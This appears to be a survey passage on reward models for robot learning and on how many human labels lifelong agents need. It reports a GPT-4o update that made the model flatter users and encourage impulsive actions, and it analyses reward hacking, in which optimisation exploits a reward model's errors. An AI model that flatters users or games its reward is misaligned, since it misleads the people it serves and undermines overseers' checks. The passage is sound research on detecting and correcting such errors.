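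Further training on robot videos helps, but almost all published recordings are successful demonstrations. A reward model trained only on those could give every video the highest score, so researchers have to find or create recordings of failures.

### How Robometer learns from a million recordings

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,059,370 pairs of a video and an instruction. The videos show people doing household tasks and 21 types of robot. About 80% of the pairs are expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that include failures, and most of those are simulated. The total overstates the number of separate performances, because one recording can produce several pairs. For example, 34,098 long recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 pairs after the researchers added the shorter skills within them, such as picking up an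 orange.

In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}.$$

The progress loss applies to individual frames of the first video. In an expert demonstration of *T* frames, the target for frame *t* is *t*/*T*, so the target is 0.25 for the second of eight frames and 1 for the last. The model assigns a probability to each of ten progress levels, and the reward is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

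The preference loss is the usual comparison loss, applied to the model's prediction of which video follows the instruction better. The success loss trains the model to predict, for each frame, whether the task is finished.

Robometer processes both videos together before it predicts a preference, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each video separately. When Liang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss instead, the rank correlation in unfamiliar scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.33. But a robot in training produces only one video at a time, so its reward comes from the progress prediction. The preference loss improves that prediction indirectly, because both predictions share one network.

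The researchers built the comparisons automatically in three ways:

1. **Different outcomes.** They pair a success with a failure at the same task and label the success as better. In one collection, called RoboArena, people had already scored partial success, so the attempt with the higher score wins.
2. **Different tasks.** They pair videos of two tasks and give the model only one of the instructions. The video that matches it wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 in every frame.
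3. **Rewinding.** They play part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf now appears to lift the cup and bring it down again. The ordinary version wins, and the progress targets for the other one fall as the cup comes down.

Training used 416,000 pairs, in 6,500 steps of 64. Labeling them by hand at ten seconds each would have taken more than 1,100 hours. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), an earlier model called ReWiND also rewinds videos, and another, VLAC, also trains on mismatched ones. Rewinding probably works less well for a task like stirring, which looks much the same forward and backward.

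### Six unfamiliar scenes

Liang and colleagues recorded new test videos in six scenes at three institutions (they give the number of videos as 976 in one place and 571 in another). The best earlier model was RoboReward, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026, *ROBOREWARD*) had trained to score finished attempts from 1 to 5. Its smaller version reached a rank correlation of 0.50, and Robometer reached 0.64. If there are no ties, RoboReward orders 75% of pairs correctly and Robometer 82%.

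The paper summarises its results as an average gain of 14% in rank correlation and a relative improvement of 32% in telling successful attempts from suboptimal ones. The 14% matches the absolute difference between 0.64 and 0.50. The 32% matches the score of 0.66 that the paper's text gives for Robometer, but its tables give 0.64, which would make the improvement 28%.

The larger dataset accounts for more of the gain than the new training method. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's 45,000 examples, its rank correlation was 0.55. The full dataset added another 0.09 on average but made the results worse in two of the six scenes. With the full dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.48 for a pair of small Koch arms to 0.87 for a single SO-101 arm.

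The researchers also trained versions without the preference loss or without failed attempts. The table shows the rank correlation and, in brackets, how much higher the average final reward was for successes than for failures.

| Training | Six unfamiliar scenes | Unseen simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.11) |
| Preferences added, no failed attempts | 0.54 (0.24) | 0.74 (0.22) |
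| Preferences and failed attempts | 0.64 (0.32) | 0.92 (0.46) |

In the unfamiliar scenes, the preference loss raised the rank correlation by 0.23 without any real failures in the training data. Adding failed attempts raised it by another 0.10. In simulation, the failures helped more than the preference loss, perhaps because the researchers made both the training and test failures by adding random noise to successful movements.

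Rewinding was the most useful of the three kinds of comparison. Without it, the correlation in the unfamiliar scenes fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without pairs from different tasks and 0.59 without pairs of different outcomes. Rewinding is also the easiest kind to produce, since it needs only one successful video.

### Training robots with the rewards

Robometer's rewards led to better policies than RoboReward's in two robot tests. In the first, a robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack in a cluttered scene. It started from π₀, a general robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After about 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. In the second test, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not raise it.

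Liang and colleagues report this as a 2.5-fold advantage, the average of the ratios for the first task (about 1.5) and the second (about 3.5). Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 85% means 17 successes.

Most of the problems came from false successes. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object or dropped the corn next to the pot. In a count from the practice runs, it correctly identified 6 successes and reported 45 false ones. Robometer correctly identified 18 and reported no false ones.

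The other two comparisons used recordings made in advance. In one, a robot learned two tasks from a mixture of good and bad attempts, and Robometer's rewards led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. In the other, each method selected 100 clips from 615 unlabelled ones, and a policy learned to imitate them. Policies trained on the clips Robometer selected succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative's. This second result measures how well Robometer selects training data, rather than how well it rewards a robot during practice.

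### Where 22 models fail

RoboReward's training data also includes artificial failures. Lee and colleagues create some by changing the instruction for a successful video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on the shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They create others by cutting videos off early. Language models write the new instructions and check the scores. With neither kind of artificial failure in the training data, the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

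To measure these errors, Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. A person had confirmed the correct score for each attempt. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just below GPT-5 mini's 0.69. The average error was 0.81 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 1.61 for the worst model. The general models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more accurate.

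The averages combine errors that differ widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of household tasks and 1.37 on another, in which a two-armed robot handled objects on a table. RoboReward's larger model was off by 1.39 points when a two-armed robot reached for a towel or unfolded it. A lifelong agent can't assume that a reward model with a good average will be reliable on the next skill the agent learns.

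Some of the mistakes would be obvious to a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel the robot was supposed to place it on.

Lee and colleagues measured how much such errors hurt learning by training a real robot on two tasks with three sources of reward. Neither task was in the reward models' training data.

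| Source of the reward | Success at moving the monkey | Success at opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts at each task. RoboReward replaced all of those judgements, but the robot was 25 percentage points worse at moving the monkey and 10 points worse at opening the drawer.

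### The same task in different words

If a reward model takes an instruction in place of labels, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning shouldn't change the reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 robot videos and an average of nine wordings of each instruction. In one example, a model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

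Jeung and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) when the task was reworded. When the new wording described the result instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The two RoboReward models gave contradictory scores for only 9% and 11% of videos, which suggests that training on scored robot videos helps. However, the test videos came from the same collections as their training data, which gave them an advantage.

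Inconsistent scores also lead to worse choices. When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several attempts, the models with fewer contradictions in their scores picked better attempts, even among models with similar average errors. A person could word the request for a skill in several ways and average the scores, but this won't help if most of the wordings produce the same mistake.

### New tasks and accidental features

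In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller reward model on 24 simulated tasks, most of them from Meta-World, the benchmark that Hejna and Sadigh used. They derived the comparisons from the simulator's own reward functions. New wordings of a familiar task lowered the model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.2 percentage points. Rewording leaves the task unchanged, though, and a lifelong agent also has to interpret instructions for tasks it has never seen.

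The model did far worse on a new task, closing a drawer, even though it had learned to reward opening one. Its accuracy fell from 93% on familiar tasks to 51%, about what guessing would give. Part of the drop comes from the test, because the simulator's reward is almost always zero until the drawer shuts, while the model predicts gradual progress. On recordings of an expert closing the drawer, the rank correlation was still 0.72, compared with 0.94 for experts on familiar tasks. The model therefore generalized partly to the new task, but 24 tasks were too few for it to learn what words like "close" mean in general.

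Krack and colleagues also criticise rewards that measure progress by time, as Robometer's do in expert demonstrations. In one recording, the expert moves the arm away from the drawer before pushing it shut. A target of *t*/*T* counts this detour as progress, so a reward model trained on such recordings could teach the robot to back away first.

Demonstrations can also mislead a reward model about which objects a person wants. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who packs a paintbrush for an art class. A robot may learn to pack paintbrushes when the person meant art supplies in general. If the next class needs modelling clay, a robot that matches objects by appearance would favour a dish scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and one that matches them by name would favour a toothbrush.

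GIFT uses a language model to compare the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and describe the likely intention in words, such as "pack art supplies". The model then checks whether each new object fits that intention. If it does, the robot treats the object as if it were the paintbrush and applies the old reward unchanged. Otherwise, the robot treats the object as irrelevant.

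Amin, Dennler and Bobu tested GIFT with more than 50 objects that were not in the demonstrations. It was better than the visual and verbal matching methods at predicting which of two movements a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. A language model that matched the objects without first inferring an intention did worse, so the inferred intention itself helps.

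The same demonstrations can fit several intentions. A demonstration with a paintbrush, for example, might be meant to cover only painting supplies, or a broader group that includes clay. GIFT has no way to detect this ambiguity and prompt the user to clarify. It also relies on a written description of every object, which a real robot would have to produce from its cameras.

### What people still have to provide

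In terms of *F*(*T*), a reward model that takes instructions can reduce the adaptation labels, *a*ₜ, to zero. The total then becomes

$$F(T) = S + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t + R(T).$$

Robometer's share of *S* is small if it includes only human judgements. People had already scored the 12,379 RoboArena recordings for another purpose. Liang and colleagues also marked when the task was finished in ten recordings from each source, because operators often keep recording after that point. This took at most two minutes per source, or at most 72 minutes for the 36 sources they list. The demonstrations took far more human work, but they should be counted separately.

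A robot may also need demonstrations to learn a new skill. A reward model that can score attempts at tying a knot may not help a robot that never gets close to tying one. Every real robot that practised with Robometer or RoboReward started from a policy that already succeeded at least 5% of the time, thanks to earlier demonstrations. In simulation, policies learned from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, but Liang and colleagues had chosen these two tasks because policies can eventually learn them from a plain success signal. For the tests with recorded attempts, they collected 20 or 30 successful demonstrations of each task.

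Labels can still improve the rewards. On a separate collection of robot failures, Robometer's rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on recordings from that collection, which has about 10,700 labelled attempts. For a skill where mistakes are expensive, an owner might prefer to pay for some labels.

Long tasks need more detailed instructions. Given only a short instruction to make coffee, Robometer predicted little progress as the robot worked through the steps, and its prediction sometimes fell. With a more detailed instruction, the predicted progress rose steadily. A language model can supply the detail. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to divide a task into smaller goals, then uses a vision-language model to estimate how many the robot has reached.

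Those estimates can jump when the model mistakes another object for the target. Yong and colleagues remove such jumps by comparing estimates with their neighbours, as with the 0.9 in the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. They use the estimates for less than 0.5% of training. After that, the policy learns from its own confidence and, with more weight, from a task-completion signal.

Krack and colleagues also keep a success signal when they train policies. If φ is their reward model's output and γ is the discount, they add

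$$\gamma\,\varphi(\text{next state}) - \varphi(\text{current state})$$

to the success reward at each step. With γ close to 1, a move that raises φ from 0.2 to 0.5 earns about 0.3, and moving back loses about the same amount. The robot therefore can't collect reward by going back and forth. In theory, this addition never changes which policy is best, so errors in φ can only slow learning down. The guarantee requires φ to depend on the complete state of the scene, though, and cameras may miss part of it.

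The success signal has to be correct. In these two studies it comes from the simulator, but in a home, someone would have to judge every practice attempt or trust a model to do it. Robometer can judge attempts automatically, so Liang and colleagues needed people only to put the objects back during practice. They still needed accurate outcomes for the 20 test trials of each finished policy.

If each new skill needs 20 such checks, a thousand skills need 20,000, so the total grows linearly with the number of skills even though nobody compares clips. A policy that passes all 20 checks could still fail up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

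Robometer could reduce the checking by picking out suspicious attempts for a person to review. In a test with 100 attempts at seven tasks, it detected an average of 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of successes. At those rates, if a robot made 1,000 attempts and failed at 100, a person would review 347 attempts, find 77 of the failures and miss the other 23.

### Completing a task and doing it well

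A reward model that measured task completion perfectly would still miss much of what people want. RoboReward's scoring rules use only the final state and ignore how long the robot took, so a robot that slams a drawer shut gets the same score of 5 as one that closes it gently. Robometer is trained on whole videos, but its comparisons mostly pair a success with a failure, the right task with the wrong one, or a video played forwards with one played backwards. None of these comparisons shows which of two complete successes a person would prefer.

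The rest of the reward can introduce preferences that nobody stated. In the dish-rack test, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 at every step until the robot succeeded, so faster attempts earned more. Rewarding speed is sensible for a plastic bowl but could be wrong for a full glass of water.

A person can put some of these wishes into the instruction. One of Robometer's test tasks is to place an object while avoiding another, and some of its training videos show tasks such as stirring three times. "Close the drawer gently" is harder to judge because the model can't measure contact forces. Liang and colleagues note that it may detect such problems only once they have a visible effect, such as something breaking. They suggest also training it to detect dangerous states, which would require safety labels.

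An agent could use corrections to learn the preferences that apply to every task, which Amin, Jiang and Singh's theory calls θ. The theory needs someone to write a reward *R* for each task, but a reward model such as Robometer could now produce *R* from a sentence describing the task. People would then only have to correct how the robot does things. Errors in *R* would still distort θ, for example if the reward model gave the highest reward for a closed drawer when the task was to open it.

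## Why a shared reward model still needs fresh labels

Once many skills share a reward model, an agent may learn the next skill from few labels or none. But the old labels can become inadequate because people change their minds, a stronger optimiser reaches errors that a weaker one never did, and a mistake in the shared model affects every skill trained on it. The labels needed to fix these problems are counted in *R*(*T*), the later relabelling. Most experiments omit this term because they end soon after the agent has learned its last task.

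### An agent that keeps notes on its user

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a method designed for preferences that change. It gives a language-model agent a written memory of each user's preferences, which the agent consults in every task. The memory consists of short notes, such as "favourite drink is Coke", and takes the place of a trained reward model. Both carry a person's feedback from one task to the next, so both can go out of date.

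The agent handles each request as follows:

1. It searches its notes for any that fit the request and the scene.
2. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question, such as "Which drink do you prefer?", and stores the answer.
3. It acts.
4. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If a similar note exists, the agent rewrites that note. Otherwise it adds a new one.

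In the paper's example, Kate asks for her favourite drink, and the agent asks what it is and brings a Coke. The next day it brings another Coke, but Kate explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by now she would rather have coffee. The agent asked what she wanted only on the first day. After that it always had a note that seemed to fit, so it could learn of a mistake only if Kate corrected it.

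Liang, Kruk and colleagues prove that an agent needs both questions and corrections. Suppose the user's preferences change at most *C* times over *T* tasks, and a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous. If the agent asks *k* well-chosen questions about each ambiguous task, each with *m* possible answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most of order

$$C + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *T* even when no task is ambiguous, because the agent can't tell from what it sees before acting that a preference has changed.

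The number of human answers can be much larger than the number of mistakes. With 1,000 tasks, 100 of them ambiguous, and four possible answers to each question, asking one question per ambiguous task leaves about 25 mistakes, ignoring constants. Asking five questions per ambiguous task leaves about 0.1 but requires 500 answers. The user also has to look at every result to notice what went wrong, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that one correction is enough to update the agent after each change, which is optimistic if several preferences change at once.

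How fast *C* grows depends on what changes. A change that affects every skill, such as a new wish for quiet in the evening, needs only one correction however many skills the agent has. But if each skill has its own preference, an agent with more skills has more preferences that can change. Suppose it learns 100 skills a year, and 5% of the preferences for learned skills change each year. It will have needed 275 corrections by the time it has 1,000 skills, and 1,050 by 2,000. Doubling the number of skills nearly quadruples the corrections, so *R*(*T*) grows faster than the number of skills.

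### Before and after the preferences change

The researchers tested PAHF on household tasks, such as fetching a drink, and on online shopping, where the agent picks one of three products or none. Language models played 40 household users and 20 shoppers, and a fixed rule judged the purchases. The household users had odd preferences so that the agent couldn't succeed by common sense.

Each agent first practised the same tasks several times with feedback, then did new tasks without it. The researchers then changed every user's preferences and repeated both stages. The table shows success rates on the tasks without feedback.

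| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than the agent with no memory at all. Its notes were wrong, but they left no ambiguity, so it rarely asked. In shopping the same agent improved, so outdated notes don't always hurt performance this much. Perhaps each product had enough features that the agent still had some to ask about.

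Corrections made the largest difference. With corrections alone, the agent came within 0.5 percentage points of PAHF on household tasks after the change and within 3.4 points in shopping. Questions helped most at the start, when they prevented mistakes that the user would otherwise have had to correct.

The "after" columns measure how well each agent recovered once it had received new feedback, but not how much the change hurt performance at first. The household columns are also hard to compare, because the agent without memory gained 12.5 points, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. Simulated users also keep correcting the agent, whereas a real person may accept the wrong drink a few times without comment, which leaves the agent's old note in place.

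### A stronger optimiser needs more labels

Labels can also become inadequate even if preferences stay the same, because harder optimisation exploits more of the reward model's errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support.

They measure optimisation by the divergence *K*, which records how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The simplest way to optimise a language model is to generate *N* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. This gives a divergence of about ln *N* − 1 when *N* is large. With *M* comparisons, the law for the best achievable improvement in true reward is roughly

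$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula assumes that the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The best of *n* such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the mean when *n* is large. *M* comparisons can include at most 2*M* different answers, and about 2*pM* of them will be relevant to the next prompt. Even with perfect labels, the agent can't do better than choose the best of those. The divergence sets a separate limit, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The lower of the two limits determines the gain.

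Each additional comparison therefore helps less. If *pM* is 1,000, the formula gives a gain of 3.7σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.3σ, and doubling the original gain to 7.4σ would take a billion times as many.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence *K* grow in step with ln(*pM*), because optimising less wastes labels and optimising more risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Each extra unit of divergence then requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, so an agent that picks the best of 1,000 answers needs roughly ten times as many labels as one that picks the best of 100. That figure is optimistic. The procedure that the researchers prove will work compares every pair in a small set of answers, so *M* comparisons cover only about √(2*M*) answers, and going from 100 answers to 1,000 would take about a hundred times as many labels.

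To test the law, the researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the true scores. The researchers recorded the highest true score each trained model reached at any number of answers. For the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, ln *M* 99.0%, √*M* 80.3% and *M* 57.1%, so this test can't distinguish the two logarithmic laws. The advantage of √(ln *M*) over ln *M* was clearer for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the labels had no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits had the same shape but explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

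No people took part, so the experiment can't show what would happen with human labels. It also used the true scores to find each peak. A developer without those scores needs more human judgements to know when to stop optimising.

The law has no term for skills, but *p* links it to them. Aouad and colleagues describe *p* as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another. If labels for one skill help with all the others, *p* stays the same as skills accumulate, and one set of labels can serve them all. If *T* skills have nothing in common, *p* is about 1/*T*, and *M* has to grow in proportion to *T* to keep the gain per skill constant. In both cases, an agent that searches ten times as hard needs at least ten times as many labels to get the full benefit, even if it learns no new skills.

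### How one mistake spreads

A flaw in a reward can spread beyond the tasks it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case in ChatGPT, which let users choose a playful "Nerdy" personality. A reward for that personality accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a feedback loop during training also spread the habit to other modes.

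The remaining third of the mentions came from modes that this reward was not meant to shape. Some of those must have been harmless, since people do ask for stories about goblins. Per response, the Nerdy personality still mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT, so most of the effect occurred where the reward applied.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an earlier, more serious case, in which an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, and that the chatbot's memory strengthened the effect. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive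 agreeableness, and its usual tests showed no problem.

Robots could inherit errors in the same way. If a shared reward model has learned to rely on an incidental feature, such as a paintbrush's shape instead of its use, every skill that involves choosing objects may go wrong.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Training several reward models and trusting a score only if they agree can fail as a safeguard. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed early on why. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text, then turned each version into five reward models, again with different seeds.

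All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one of them picked the best of many answers, models that shared its pretraining rated the pick much higher than the other models did, because they had inherited similar errors. Averaging five models with different pretraining worked better than averaging five with the same pretraining. At the largest model size, summaries chosen using different pretraining beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

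All the reward models shared some errors even though they were pretrained separately. When an assistant was trained against the average score of the five models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. In both cases, the scores from all the reward models rose.

Later work suggests that the problem goes well beyond random seeds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. The same developer had trained two of them on the same comparisons, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom".

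Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. These tests mostly use one-word answers, so they provide little evidence of how much the bias matters in a long conversation. But if a bias can remain after 100,000 comparisons, the few dozen adaptation labels for a new skill are unlikely to remove it.

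Language models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate judges may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes, even though they make fewer.

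Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel of judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Nine language models from seven families had a correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so together they were worth 2.2 votes. More judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions were ones on which people themselves disagree.

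Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistical method can use judges' scores alone to detect errors the judges share. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have received three extra points from every judge for sounding confident. The scores are identical in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel, such as a human label or an answer key, can distinguish them.

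Shared errors also become more harmful as optimisation increases. Afrin and Shihab show that choosing the best of *N* answers can overstate the chosen answer's quality by as much as √(2*v* ln *N*), plus any constant offset, where *v* measures the spread of the panel's average error. Adding judges reduces *v* only down to the part that comes from errors they share.

### One correction can repair many skills

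Sharing also makes errors easier to repair. OpenAI addressed the goblins in stories, emails and computer code together by retiring the Nerdy personality and removing the faulty reward. It began withdrawing the agreeable version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, which reversed the change in every kind of conversation at once.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a more targeted repair on five reward models, each of which turns a text into a long list of numbers, *h*, before computing its score. To find the part of *h* that reflects length, the researchers took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions. The average difference between the two kinds of answer gives a direction *u*, scaled to length 1. The repair removes that direction from every text the model scores:

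$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The correction needs no new human comparisons or retraining. In the model most biased toward long answers, it reduced the correlation between length and reward on a broad benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07, even though it was derived only from mathematics problems. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose among 64 answers to new mathematics problems, their accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

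A similar correction reduced the models' penalty on answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure". To choose among answers to open-ended requests, however, Fein and colleagues built a new length correction from such requests instead of reusing the one for mathematics. A correction for one kind of task may therefore need adjusting for another.

Flattery was harder to remove. Even on questions the reward models could answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction couldn't reduce this without also making them less likely to agree with users who were right.

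A correction to a shared reward model spreads across the tasks that use it, even if the correction is bad. Developers had tried to stop several newer reward models from preferring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Someone has to check a shared correction on many skills, including those that worked well before.

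### When uncertainty can direct the labels

A lifelong agent could save labels by asking for them only where its reward model is uncertain. PAHF supports this idea: on the household tasks before the change, adding questions to corrections raised success from 67.9% to 70.5%. The personalised reward model PReF also needed far fewer comparisons when it chose its questions by uncertainty.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, which found that labelling examples on which several models disagreed worked no better than labelling random ones. Afrin and Shihab also tried selecting training data by disagreement, but with only three training runs they could neither show a benefit nor rule one out.

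The labels a reward model needs probably depend on why it is wrong. A robot that has never handled glass may give uncertain scores to clips of glassware, so labels for those clips are likely to be useful. But the household agent with outdated notes was certain and wrong, and so were the nine judges when they agreed on a wrong answer. An agent that requests labels only when it is uncertain will never request them for such cases, so people also need to check some skills at random, including those the agent is most confident about.

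### What spot checks add to the total

Suppose people check a fixed fraction *f* of the skills, with *n* judgements for each. If a fraction *g* of the skills are faulty and each repair takes *r* labels, the total, with no other labels, is

$$F(T) = S + f\,(n + gr)\,T.$$

With 20 judgements per check, faults in 2% of skills and 500 labels per repair, checking every skill takes an average of 30 labels per skill. Checking only one skill in ten lowers that average to three. The total is much smaller, but it still grows linearly with the number of skills because *f* stays constant.

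Checking a random sample of skills catches shared faults more reliably than unrelated ones. Among 1,000 skills, 20 would be faulty, and checking 100 at random would find about two. If the faults are unrelated, the other 18 stay in use. If a single error in the shared reward model affects 5% of skills, the chance that all 100 checked skills are free of it is below 1%. A random sample of 59 skills is enough to detect such an error with 95% probability, whether the agent has a thousand skills or a million. Both figures assume that the error is visible in every affected skill that people check.

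Language models could do some of the checking, but they can't remove the linear growth. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels needed. That would reduce the two judgements per skill in the example to one.

If preferences or the reward model keep changing, people also have to recheck old skills. The table assumes that the agent learns 100 skills a year and each check takes 20 judgements. It leaves out repairs.

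| Skills that people check | Judgements by 1,000 skills | Judgements by 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Every new skill, once | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| One new skill in ten, once | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| One in ten of all learned skills, every year | 11,000 | 42,000 |
| 59 random skills, every year | 11,800 | 23,600 |

By the time the agent has learned 2,000 skills, checking a tenth of all learned skills every year has used more judgements than checking every new skill once. The yearly sample of 59 keeps the annual work constant, but its total still grows in proportion to the number of skills here, because the agent takes twice as long to learn twice as many. The total would grow more slowly than the number of skills only if the agent learned more skills each year. A shared error that appeared just after one year's check could then reach more new skills before the next.
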